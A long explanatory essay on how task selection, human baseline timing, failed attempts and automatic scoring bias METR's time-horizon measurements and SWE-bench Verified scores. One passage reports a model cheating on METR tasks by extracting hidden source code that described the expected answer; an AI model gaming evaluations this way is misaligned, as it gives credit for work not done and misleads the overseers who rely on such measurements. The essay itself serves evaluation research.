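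Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, and others were badly written. Messy code matters less to an attacker, who may need a program to work only once, than to a maintainer who has to work with it for years. On a dangerous-capability benchmark, rejections over style are therefore weak evidence that a model is less dangerous than its score suggests. METR also cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, and that better prompting might fix many of the problems.

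The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one of those issues. This result is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while the maintainers judged whether particular patches were correct. A patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong. The samples differed too, since OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing and METR's 27 issues were not a random selection.

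METR's evidence about the trend is much weaker. Scores based on the maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1).

### Why the time horizon doubled faster

Time horizons also rose surprisingly fast on SWE-bench Verified. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that they doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with about every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

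| Model | Time horizon on METR's tasks | Time horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old version) | 18.2 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 29.0 minutes | 16.9 minutes |
| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes |

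Most of the disagreement is about the weaker models, and Kwa and colleagues attribute it to how the two sets of tasks were timed. METR mostly timed people doing its tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues had to rely on OpenAI's reviewers, who had estimated how long an engineer would need after a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors did not get those hours. When they tried four tasks from the "under 15 minutes" group, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of the longest attempts, was about 33 minutes, while Kwa and colleagues had counted each task in that group as 3.9 minutes. The estimates were about right for two tasks from the "1–4 hours" group.

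Weak models mostly solve short tasks. If the times for those tasks are too low, weak models get time horizons that are too short, and later progress looks faster than it was. The error is roughly the right size to explain why Claude 3 Opus has a time horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench but 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks. Multiplying 0.8 by the ratio of 33 to 3.9 gives about 7 minutes. This is only a rough check, because it depends on four tasks.

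Errors in the time estimates could produce the steeper trend without any selection bias, so the trend is not good evidence that OpenAI's filter distorted measured progress. Those errors don't explain why o1 did better on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks. The difference could be due to cleaner tasks, exposure in training or chance.

The choice of grader also makes a large difference. In its study of maintainers, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes using the automatic tests to judge success, and about 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions. The range of task lengths was too narrow to show whether the doubling time also differed.

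### How much of the doubling was a correction

GPT-4o's score rose by about 17 points when OpenAI replaced the original benchmark with Verified, and the smaller share of long tasks explains at most 5 of those points. This upper bound assumes that GPT-4o solved none of the 45 long tasks in Verified, so it solved about 36.5% of the other 455. If long tasks had kept their original share of 22.2%, its score would have been about 28%, or about 5 points lower. A shift towards quicker tasks among those under an hour may account for a few more points of the gain.

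Most of the rest of the increase in GPT-4o's score probably came from correcting an error. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, and reviewers had flagged unfair tests in 61.1%, so at least one reviewer objected to the tests in about nine out of ten removed tasks. But one objection was enough to remove a task, and some of the removed tasks must have been fair but hard. GPT-4o would score between 16% and 33% on a repaired version of the whole sample, assuming that its passes on the removed tasks were genuine and that those tasks would be no easier than the kept ones after repair. The evidence suggests a score in the upper half of that range. OpenAI could have narrowed the range by repairing the tests for a random sample of removed tasks and running GPT-4o on them again.

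The upper end is also right only if GPT-4o's passes on Verified were correct. Yu and colleagues found that a fifth of the passes among the top 30 agents were wrong. If the same were true of GPT-4o, its score of 33% would fall to about 27%.

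## METR's time horizon and the human attempts that set task length

A selection rule can distort a result without removing any tasks. To calculate time horizons, METR estimates how long each task takes a person, mostly from the attempts of people who finished. Leaving out failed attempts tends to make tasks look shorter than they are, which makes the models that solve them look less capable.

### From human attempts to a time horizon

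People attempt the tasks, mostly under the same conditions as the AI agents, and METR uses the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as the task's length. For two times, this is the square root of their product, so 1 hour and 4 hours give 2 hours, while the ordinary mean is 2.5. Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the method, found that the geometric mean predicts models' success better than the ordinary mean, because the logarithms of the times roughly follow a bell curve.

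Next, each model attempts every task several times. The original study used about eight runs per task, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a current procedure with six. Software scores the runs, and METR turns partial scores into a pass or a fail using a threshold based on human performance. It then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

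Here $p$ is the model's probability of solving a task of length $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply this probability falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the expression in brackets is zero and $p$ is 50%, so $h$ is the time horizon.

Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. If a model's 50% horizon is one hour and the factor is five, the curve predicts 80% success on 12-minute tasks and, because it is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, 20% success on five-hour tasks.

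Time horizons are averages over many tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not the time a model spends working, and models usually finish several times faster.

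METR estimates the trend by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. In the original study, horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, gives a doubling time of 196.5 days.

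### Who attempted the tasks

METR calls the people it times baseliners. The original study drew almost all of its tasks from three sets:

| Task set | Number of tasks | Baseliners | How METR set the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST: software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning | 97 | Outside contractors | Geometric mean of successful times, or an estimate |
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research | 7 | Outside contractors | Fixed at 8 hours |
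| SWAA: single steps, such as choosing the right file | 66 | METR staff | Geometric mean of successful times |

The contractors were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. On HCAST, it paid a bonus for completing a task and another for doing so faster than other baseliners.

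The people who attempted the tasks often failed. Kwa and colleagues count 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, of which 286 (51%) succeeded. An appendix gives the same 286 successes out of about 460 attempts on HCAST alone, which would be 62%. On the longer tasks, the success rate was often below 50%. METR's staff succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the SWAA tasks, but those tasks take seconds, and METR had dropped any that more than one person failed.

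Some tasks have no usable human time. In the original study, researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks from evidence such as the time taken in quality checks or on similar tasks. METR's later suite has 228 tasks, with about four human attempts each, and Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Measured times are least common among the longest tasks, with only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more having one.

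RE-Bench avoids the problem of failed attempts by giving contractors a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. The pass mark for models was the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours, so low scores brought it down instead of being left out of the data.

### What an unfinished attempt shows

Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, after 2 and 3 hours, and two give up, after 6 and 8 hours. METR's method uses only the two completed attempts, so the task's length is their geometric mean, $\sqrt{2 \times 3}$, or about 2.4 hours. But the two people who gave up had each spent more than twice that long. Statisticians call their attempts censored because we know only that the task takes each of them longer than the time they spent.

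Survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use when some patients outlive a study, can include such attempts. The simplest version, the exponential model, assumes that a person has the same chance of finishing in every hour, however long they have already worked. If the rate of finishing is $\lambda$ per hour, someone who finishes at time $t$ contributes $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$ to the likelihood of the data, and someone who gives up at time $t$ contributes $e^{-\lambda t}$. For these four people, the likelihood is

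$$L(\lambda) = \lambda^2 e^{-(2+3+6+8)\lambda} = \lambda^2 e^{-19\lambda}$$

This is largest when $\lambda = 2/19$. The mean time to finish is therefore 19/2, or 9.5 hours, which is the total time everyone spent divided by the number of people who finished. The median is $9.5 \ln 2$, or 6.6 hours.

Part of the jump from 2.4 to 9.5 hours comes from switching from the geometric mean, which METR uses, to the arithmetic mean. An exponential distribution with a mean of 9.5 hours has a geometric mean of about 5.3 hours, so by METR's measure, counting the failures slightly more than doubles the task's estimated length.

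Assuming a constant chance of finishing is unrealistic, because someone seven hours into a task has usually made progress or got badly stuck. But the assumption matters little in this example. If the logarithms of the times instead follow a bell curve, as they roughly do in METR's data, the geometric mean is about 6 hours.

Both models also assume that the people who gave up would have been as likely to finish, had they continued, as those who had worked equally long and carried on. If they quit because they were stuck, even the corrected length is too short. If they lacked the background for the task, they may not belong in an estimate of how long an expert needs, in which case the corrected length is too long. All of these estimates are rough because only two people finished, and METR has only about four attempts per task.

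### Why METR leaves the failures out

Kwa and colleagues' practical reason is that estimating how the chance of success rises with time on each task would take many more attempts than METR could easily collect. They also wanted to exclude failures with causes that don't apply to models. Some baseliners lacked the expertise for a task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, possibly because they were bored or interrupted. The pay scheme made this worse, since a contractor could often expect to earn more by guessing quickly or giving up early and moving on to another task.

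These are good reasons not to treat every failure as a sign that the task is hard, but not all of them justify discarding the attempt. A qualified person who is called away after six hours has still shown that they needed more than six. Slow attempts are also more likely to be interrupted, so discarding interrupted attempts leaves a sample with too many fast ones.

Quick failed guesses, however, have little effect on the estimate, whether they are counted or left out. If the two people in the example had given up after 6 and 8 minutes instead of 6 and 8 hours, the mean under the exponential model would be 2.6 hours, compared with 2.5 from the successes alone. The size of the bias therefore depends on both the number of failed attempts and how long they lasted.

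Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that using only successful human attempts makes task lengths too short and so underestimates the models. They expect the bias to be worst when people fail for reasons that would also make a model fail, such as having to guess. They also expect it to be larger on long tasks, in which case METR may be underestimating the pace of progress too. In a later METR post on the method's limits, Kwa writes that treating a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes longer than X hours would increase the measured lengths. For comparison, switching from the geometric to the arithmetic mean of successful times would raise the averages by about 25%.

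However, the baseliners come to each task without the background knowledge of someone who does the same work every day, so METR thinks its task lengths probably overstate the time an expert would need on the job. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, and contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. For example, one fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

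The models' success rates on these issues were more consistent with the contractors' times than with the maintainers'. A one-hour task is therefore best understood as an hour's work for a skilled newcomer. That may be a fair comparison for a hacker exploring an unfamiliar network, but not for an employee attacking a system they helped to build.

### How people score on their own tasks

METR can also fit its curve to the baseliners' results, counting their failures as it would a model's. Kwa and colleagues report that this gives people a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers think this figure is artificially low because many failures seemed to result from the pay scheme. It is shorter than o3's 110 minutes, but they warn against comparing human and model horizons directly.

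The low figure shows how demanding METR's definition of task length is. About half of the people who complete a one-hour task take less than an hour. If only half of all attempts succeed, about a quarter of the people who try the task finish within its official length. A model with a one-hour horizon can therefore be more reliable on such tasks than the people who set their lengths.

The LessWrong essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring models against this human success rate instead of a fixed 50%. The new horizon is the task length at which the human and model success curves cross, with the model more reliable than the baseliners on all shorter tasks. On this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months on METR's measure over the same period.

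This measure is very sensitive to the human data. Success falls with task length for both people and models, and when the two curves fall at nearly the same rate, a small change in either can enormously shift the point where they cross. The horizon in the title of a follow-up, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, is more than 800,000 years. If better-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on this measure would be 35.9 minutes. The follow-up argues that the forecast date for reaching human level is steadier, moving only from early to late 2026. But the horizon is useless as a measure of capability if a plausible change in how METR pays people can alter it that much.

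### What happens when the failures count

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed METR's data without treating task lengths as exact. It accounted for failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task, and the tasks that no baseliner completed. Counting the failures raised time horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

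The level can change much more than the trend because METR measures growth as a ratio. If every task takes 40% longer than METR recorded, a model with a measured horizon of 10 minutes has a true horizon of 14 minutes, and a successor measured at 20 minutes has a true horizon of 28. The successor's horizon is still twice as long. In the formula, multiplying every $t$ by a constant $c$ adds $\log c$ to both $\log t$ and $\log h$, so every point on the trend line moves up by the same distance and the slope doesn't change.

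The failures were more common on long tasks, so the correction is probably not constant, but this has little effect on the doubling time over the full period. A rise from GPT-2's 2 seconds to 12 hours, roughly what METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, is about 14.4 doublings, while a 47% increase is a little over half a doubling. Even if the whole correction applied to the newest model and none of it to GPT-2, the doubling time would fall by only about 4%. ErnestScribbler's result is therefore expected given such a wide range of task lengths, and it is weaker evidence about shorter periods.

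This stability is reassuring for long-range forecasts. Kwa and colleagues calculate that, given o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

But a company deciding whether to release a particular model needs to know the level of its horizon, which is much less certain. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between baseliners would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a model's measured horizon were 5 hours, its true horizon could then be anywhere from about 2 hours to more than 11. If a safety rule applied at 8 hours, the company could not tell from METR's result whether the model had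 crossed that threshold.

### Errors that could bend the trend

An error that grows with task length changes the slope. The change is larger over a short period because horizons have grown less. The table shows the effect if the newest model's horizon were wrong by a factor of two and the oldest model's were right.

| Measured growth in horizon | Doublings | If the newest horizon is really twice as long | If it is really half as long |
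|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | 13.3 | Doubling time 7% shorter | Doubling time 8% longer |
| 12-fold, such as from 1 to 12 hours | 3.6 | Doubling time 22% shorter | Doubling time 39% longer |

Such an error could arise if stronger people do the harder tasks. If METR timed its short tasks with typical engineers and its long ones with engineers who are twice as fast, a long task recorded at 10 hours would take a typical engineer 20. Newer models, which solve the long tasks, would then have horizons that are too short relative to those of older models, and progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the necessary data.

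The problem can arise even if METR did not assign people this way. If only the best baseliners can finish a hard task, using only the times of successful attempts selects for skill more strongly as tasks get harder. Hacking contests that record only the first team to solve each puzzle select for skill even more strongly. Counting failures corrects some of this, but a model that treats all baseliners as interchangeable can't separate the effect of a hard task from that of a weak baseliner.

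Errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could bias the trend in either direction. In the later METR post, Kwa argues that the wide range of task lengths protects the estimate of the long-run doubling time from such errors. But Kwa also relays a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. If the estimates are too long, METR would overstate the speedup.

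Some of the estimates look doubtful. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task that the contributor wrote in an easy version and a hard one. METR's dataset listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. An isolated mistake like this adds noise and may not change the trend, but it suggests that nobody had compared the two estimates.

The problem has grown as models have improved. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) warned against taking METR's 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, partly because METR has fewer very long tasks than shorter ones, and guesses their lengths more often. The figure's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was labelling any measurement above 16 hours on its existing tasks as unreliable.

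In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even the strongest models can fail these longer tasks, but including them makes the result depend more on METR's estimates of how long people would take.

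Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Four minutes of this overhead doubles the measured length of a four-minute task but barely changes that of an eight-hour one. Unlike the low time estimates for SWE-bench Verified, this would make weaker models' horizons too long and later progress look too slow.

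This overhead might also help explain a pattern Nguyen and Fithian found across 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So even if METR has timed every task correctly, a steady doubling time does not necessarily mean that ability is rising steadily.

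Curve-fitting can also introduce uneven errors. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. Fixing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, which slightly reduced the measured rate of progress. This correction is smaller than the one for failed attempts.

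### Reporting human baselines

Evaluators in other fields of AI have similar problems with human comparisons. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines and provides a checklist for reporting them. It recommends that evaluators define the population their participants should represent, explain how they recruited and paid them, and report the uncertainty in the results. It also recommends testing people and models under comparable conditions and sharing data where possible.

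METR already describes its baseliners and their incentives, and it publishes its analysis code and data. For a measure based on completion times, it would also be especially useful to report how long each failed attempt lasted and why it ended, which task lengths are estimates, and which anonymised person attempted which task. Analysts could then compare people on the tasks they shared and check whether the faster ones had done more of the hard tasks.

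METR could also assign tasks at random among qualified people, which would prevent stronger baseliners from ending up with the harder tasks. Paying by the hour would remove the incentive to give up early, although some people might then work more slowly.

Having four people attempt each of the 26 long tasks that have no measured time, at eight hours or more per attempt, would take at least 832 hours. That is about a third of the 2,529 hours that all the human attempts in the original study took. Timing a random sample of these tasks would take fewer hours and would be enough to check whether the estimates are too high or too low on average. If individual estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two, accurate times for eight tasks would give the average error to within about 28% (one standard error). METR would have to include the people who failed, or the new times would be too short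 for the same reason as the old ones.

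## METR's preference for clean, automatically scored tasks

METR's time horizons describe only the kinds of work in its task suite, however accurately METR times people. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with clear success criteria that software can check. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR acknowledges that the tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work. They are also cleaner than the problems an AI system would face if it tried to obtain money or computers without its developers' permission.

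### What the rules leave out

The rules make tasks cheaper to run and fairer to both people and models, but each one excludes some kinds of work.

| Rule | Examples of excluded work |
|---|---|
| The instructions and files contain everything needed | Work that relies on past conversations, unwritten knowledge or colleagues |
| The goal is clear | Choosing which problem to work on |
| Software can score the result | Writing a strategy, or judging whether an argument is sound |
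| The model can work through text | Using a program that responds only to mouse clicks |
| The task can't easily be split up | Searching ten million words for one fact |

The last rule exists because many people, or many copies of a model, could share such work. METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This is a sensible way to measure difficulty, but an attacker can also run many copies of a model. A model with a one-hour time horizon might do serious damage by repeating a one-hour attack on a thousand companies.

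In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin highlights five differences that Kwa and colleagues listed between their tasks and real ones. Software scores every METR task. The model never has to cooperate or compete with other agents, and it seldom has to ration a limited resource. A single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and little in the environment changes unless the model changes it. An intruder in a real company's network has a harder time, because administrators may reset passwords and block accounts during the attack, and one careless command can reveal it.

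Features like these also make work harder for people. Time horizons partly account for this, because harder tasks usually take people longer. Horizons will be too long only if the excluded work is harder for models than clean work that takes people just as long.

The automatic-scoring rule could also distort the trend. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. As Newsroom America explains, this has driven gains in coding and maths, where software can check the answer, but is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm. Because METR's tasks can be scored automatically, developers can also train models on similar tasks. If models improve faster on these than on the tasks METR excludes, the suite will overstate progress on the full range of work.

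### The January 2026 revision

METR's January 2026 update to its task suite amounts to a natural experiment. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It also changed the definition or human time of another 53, leaving only 102 tasks the same. The additions were HCAST tasks that had passed quality checks since the original study. METR removed or changed tasks mostly because they had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy ways for models to cheat.

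METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and recent progress looked faster:

| Measure | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
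| Horizon of o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The doubling time since 2019 didn't change, but this is a weak test because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The recent trend became steeper because estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, horizons grew 16-fold on the old suite and 59-fold on the new one. About two-thirds of the extra growth, measured in doublings, comes from the lower estimate for GPT-4.

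METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests, but this seems to have mattered little. Three models had similar horizons on the new tasks with either program. METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old program, so the switch can't explain the 35% fall in that model's horizon. The trends since 2023 use slightly different sets of models, which may account for some of the change.

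METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, a natural result of updating the suite "without having a rigid selection criteria". It still considers the new suite an improvement. In its post on the method's limits, METR (2026) concedes that the wider set of tasks the suite represents is not well defined, so reasonable extrapolations could give quite different trends.

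The trend may be steeper partly because METR corrected scoring errors. When METR repairs a task whose scoring wrongly rejected good solutions, the repair gives strong models credit for their work, while weak models still fail. Comparing the models on only the 102 unchanged tasks would help show how much the repairs and additions mattered.

The new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old estimate's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But METR points out that this interval describes how the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share 155. METR calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and runs from the suite and redoing the analysis. Those samples can contain more or fewer of each kind of task in the suite, but never a kind that METR's rules exclude. The interval therefore accounts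 for chance in which eligible tasks METR built, but not for selection bias from the rules.

The difference affects forecasts of when models will reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours). Getting there from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours requires about five doublings, which would take 2.2 years at the old rate since 2023, 1.8 years at the new rate for the same period, and 1.2 years at the new rate since 2024.

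### Messier tasks and stricter scoring

Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of cleanliness within their original suite. They rated every task that takes people at least a minute on 16 "messiness" factors, meant to capture how real work differs from their tasks. Models did worse on the messier half of these tasks than on the cleaner half. Witkin notes that no model solved more than 30% of the messier half and argues that this should have been METR's main result.

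That figure covers only models available by early 2025. It also averages over tasks of many lengths, so it can't be compared directly with a time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon could score below 30% if most of the messy tasks took people several hours. Still, the comparison suggests that clean tasks make models look more capable than they would on typical work. The evidence on the trend is more favourable to METR, since Kwa and colleagues found no sign that models were improving more slowly on the messier half of the tasks.

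But even the messier tasks had to pass METR's rules, so the comparison can't show how models do on work that software cannot score. The LessWrong essay *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* has the same limit. It looked for features that make a task unusually easy or hard for models given its length, and found almost no significant effects. One explanation it gives is that the suite contains only software tasks that can be graded automatically. Similarly, a study of professional basketball players might find that height hardly matters, because teams have already selected for it.

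METR has also compared automatic scoring with holistic scoring, in which a person judges whether the work as a whole is good enough to use. In a 2025 study, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source projects. The model passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts, but none of the patches that METR reviewed was ready to merge. Some of the faults were only in documentation or code quality, as in the maintainers' reviews of SWE-bench patches.

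Automatic scoring also becomes harder to interpret when models cheat. METR (2026) reports a higher rate of detected cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Counting them as failures assumes that it couldn't have solved the task honestly. Dropping them adds another inclusion rule, one that depends on the model's behaviour.

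### Other kinds of work

Requiring that tasks can be done through text greatly affects the length of the estimated time horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for visual computer use, in which a model views a screen and operates the mouse and keyboard, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. If a model's software horizon were one hour, its computer-use horizon would be about a minute.

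The trend is less affected, because METR found similar exponential growth in other domains. If AI systems improved at computer use as fast as they have at software tasks since 2023, they would close a gap of 40 to 100 times in about two years. How much the gap matters for dangerous capabilities depends on the threat. A hacker can do much of the work from a command line, but an AI system posing as a remote employee would probably have to use office software and join video calls.

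A time horizon may mean little in some domains, because the measure relies on human time being a good guide to how hard a task is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a low correlation between human time and difficulty for models on video-understanding tasks, and that Mertens and colleagues later found human time a poor predictor of success across a broad range of economically relevant work. If models often fail two-minute tasks and pass two-hour ones, the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50% doesn't separate what they can do from what they can't.

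### How much a few tasks matter

Even among software tasks, the result depends on which ones METR happens to have. The suite has only about 230 tasks covering lengths from one second to 30 hours, so the kinds of task that are common at a given length strongly affect the result. Barry, a METR researcher, wrote in METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions that this creates more uncertainty than any choice in the analysis, often a factor of two in either direction.

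For example, METR could reasonably have required that all its tasks be private, so that models could not have seen the answers in training. When Barry dropped the 34 public tasks, most models' horizons changed by only 5–10%, some up and some down. But the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that fall came from RE-Bench, which makes up just five tasks in the new suite. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100% of its runs, compared with 0–50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry thinks the scores are probably legitimate, since these are optimisation tasks and Opus 4.6 is especially good at those. Even so, a few tasks of one type added almost five hours to the estimate.

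Witkin is more worried about memorised answers. Witkin identified 35 HCAST task families in the original suite. METR's documentation listed 11 of them as having public solutions and another 10 as having public tasks but no public solutions. Barry's test suggests that memorisation did not greatly inflate most models' horizons, but it isn't conclusive, because a private task could still resemble a published problem.

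The shape of the fitted curve can also cause a model's estimated horizon to fall when its results improve. When Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because occasional failures on easy tasks make METR's fitted curve shallower, so removing them made the curve steeper and it reached 50% at a shorter task length. Across the alternative curves that Barry considered reasonable, recent models' horizons fell by up to 35%.

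*How to game the METR plot*, another critique, argues that because METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves just one more task is almost guaranteed to stay on the trend line. This effect can't explain the rise from seconds to hours, which required models to solve most of the suite. The argument is more plausible near the top, where few tasks are left to solve.

Nguyen and Fithian traced another distortion to the way difficulty varies with length. Their model gives each task $i$ a difficulty $\theta_i$ and each AI system $j$ an ability $\alpha_j$:

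$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j - \beta\,\theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \text{family effect} + \text{task effect}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability of success, $T_i$ is the human time and $\beta$ is the same for every system. METR's method amounts to assuming that $f$ is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian allowed $f$ to curve and found the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. They then tested their model on task families they had left out when fitting it, and it predicted the results better than a straight-line version on all 12 of their measures.

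A small change in a model's success rate changes its horizon a lot where the curve is flat. Some systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes got new estimates outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. Both versions of GPT-4 are in this range, which may be why their horizons changed so much in the January revision. If so, much of the apparent speed-up came from the part of the scale where horizon length is the least informative measure of ability.

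The analysis also partly supports METR. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled each system's ability $\alpha_j$ and plotted it directly, the points almost matched METR's chart, and were closer to it than their own corrected horizons were. So METR's chart may track growing ability on these tasks well even where its values in minutes are misleading. The match depends on $f$ being nearly straight over most of its range, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that $f$ could be unusually flat or steep for tasks longer than those in the suite.

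### What the 16-hour limit meant

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. This limit applied to the task suite, which was nearly saturated. It did not mark a threshold for danger or mean that models had stopped improving.

The likely reason is the shortage of long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks used to estimate the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, so METR needed much longer ones. Even the revised suite had only 31 tasks of at least eight hours, and none longer than 30 hours.

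Suppose a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. Under METR's curve, doubling the 50% horizon from 16 to 32 hours would raise the model's success rate on 15-hour tasks only from 51% to 66%, which is four or five more successes on 31 tasks of about that length. If the tasks were a random sample, the success rate would have a standard error of about nine points from the selection of tasks alone, so METR could barely distinguish the two models. A model with a 32-hour horizon should also solve more than half of even the longest tasks, so METR would have to estimate the 50% point by extending the curve beyond its data.

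The November 2026 update from Kinniment and colleagues, which used longer tasks, put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is between METR's January estimates of 131 days for progress since 2023 and 89 days for progress since 2024. The figures don't show whether progress sped up or slowed down between the two reports, because the tasks and models also changed.

Making tasks longer doesn't necessarily make them more realistic. METR notes that every task in the earlier suite is self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months need collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that a model can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works completely independently, and researchers can't tell which from self-contained tasks.

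### Judgement and real work

METR also used the November update to test work that depends on judgement. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tests cover some of the work that METR's usual rules leave out, and the results suggest that its horizons overstate how well models do such work. METR would need to repeat the tests on successive models to find out whether progress is also slower there.

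METR originally argued that even if its time horizon estimates were wrong by a factor of 10, the trend would still lead within a decade to systems that can do software tasks that take humans days or weeks. At a doubling time of seven months, an error of that size would delay the forecast by about two years. Witkin replies that the errors vary from task to task. For instance, specialists might finish the long tasks much faster than METR's contractors did, which would mean that time horizons have grown more slowly than METR's estimates suggest.

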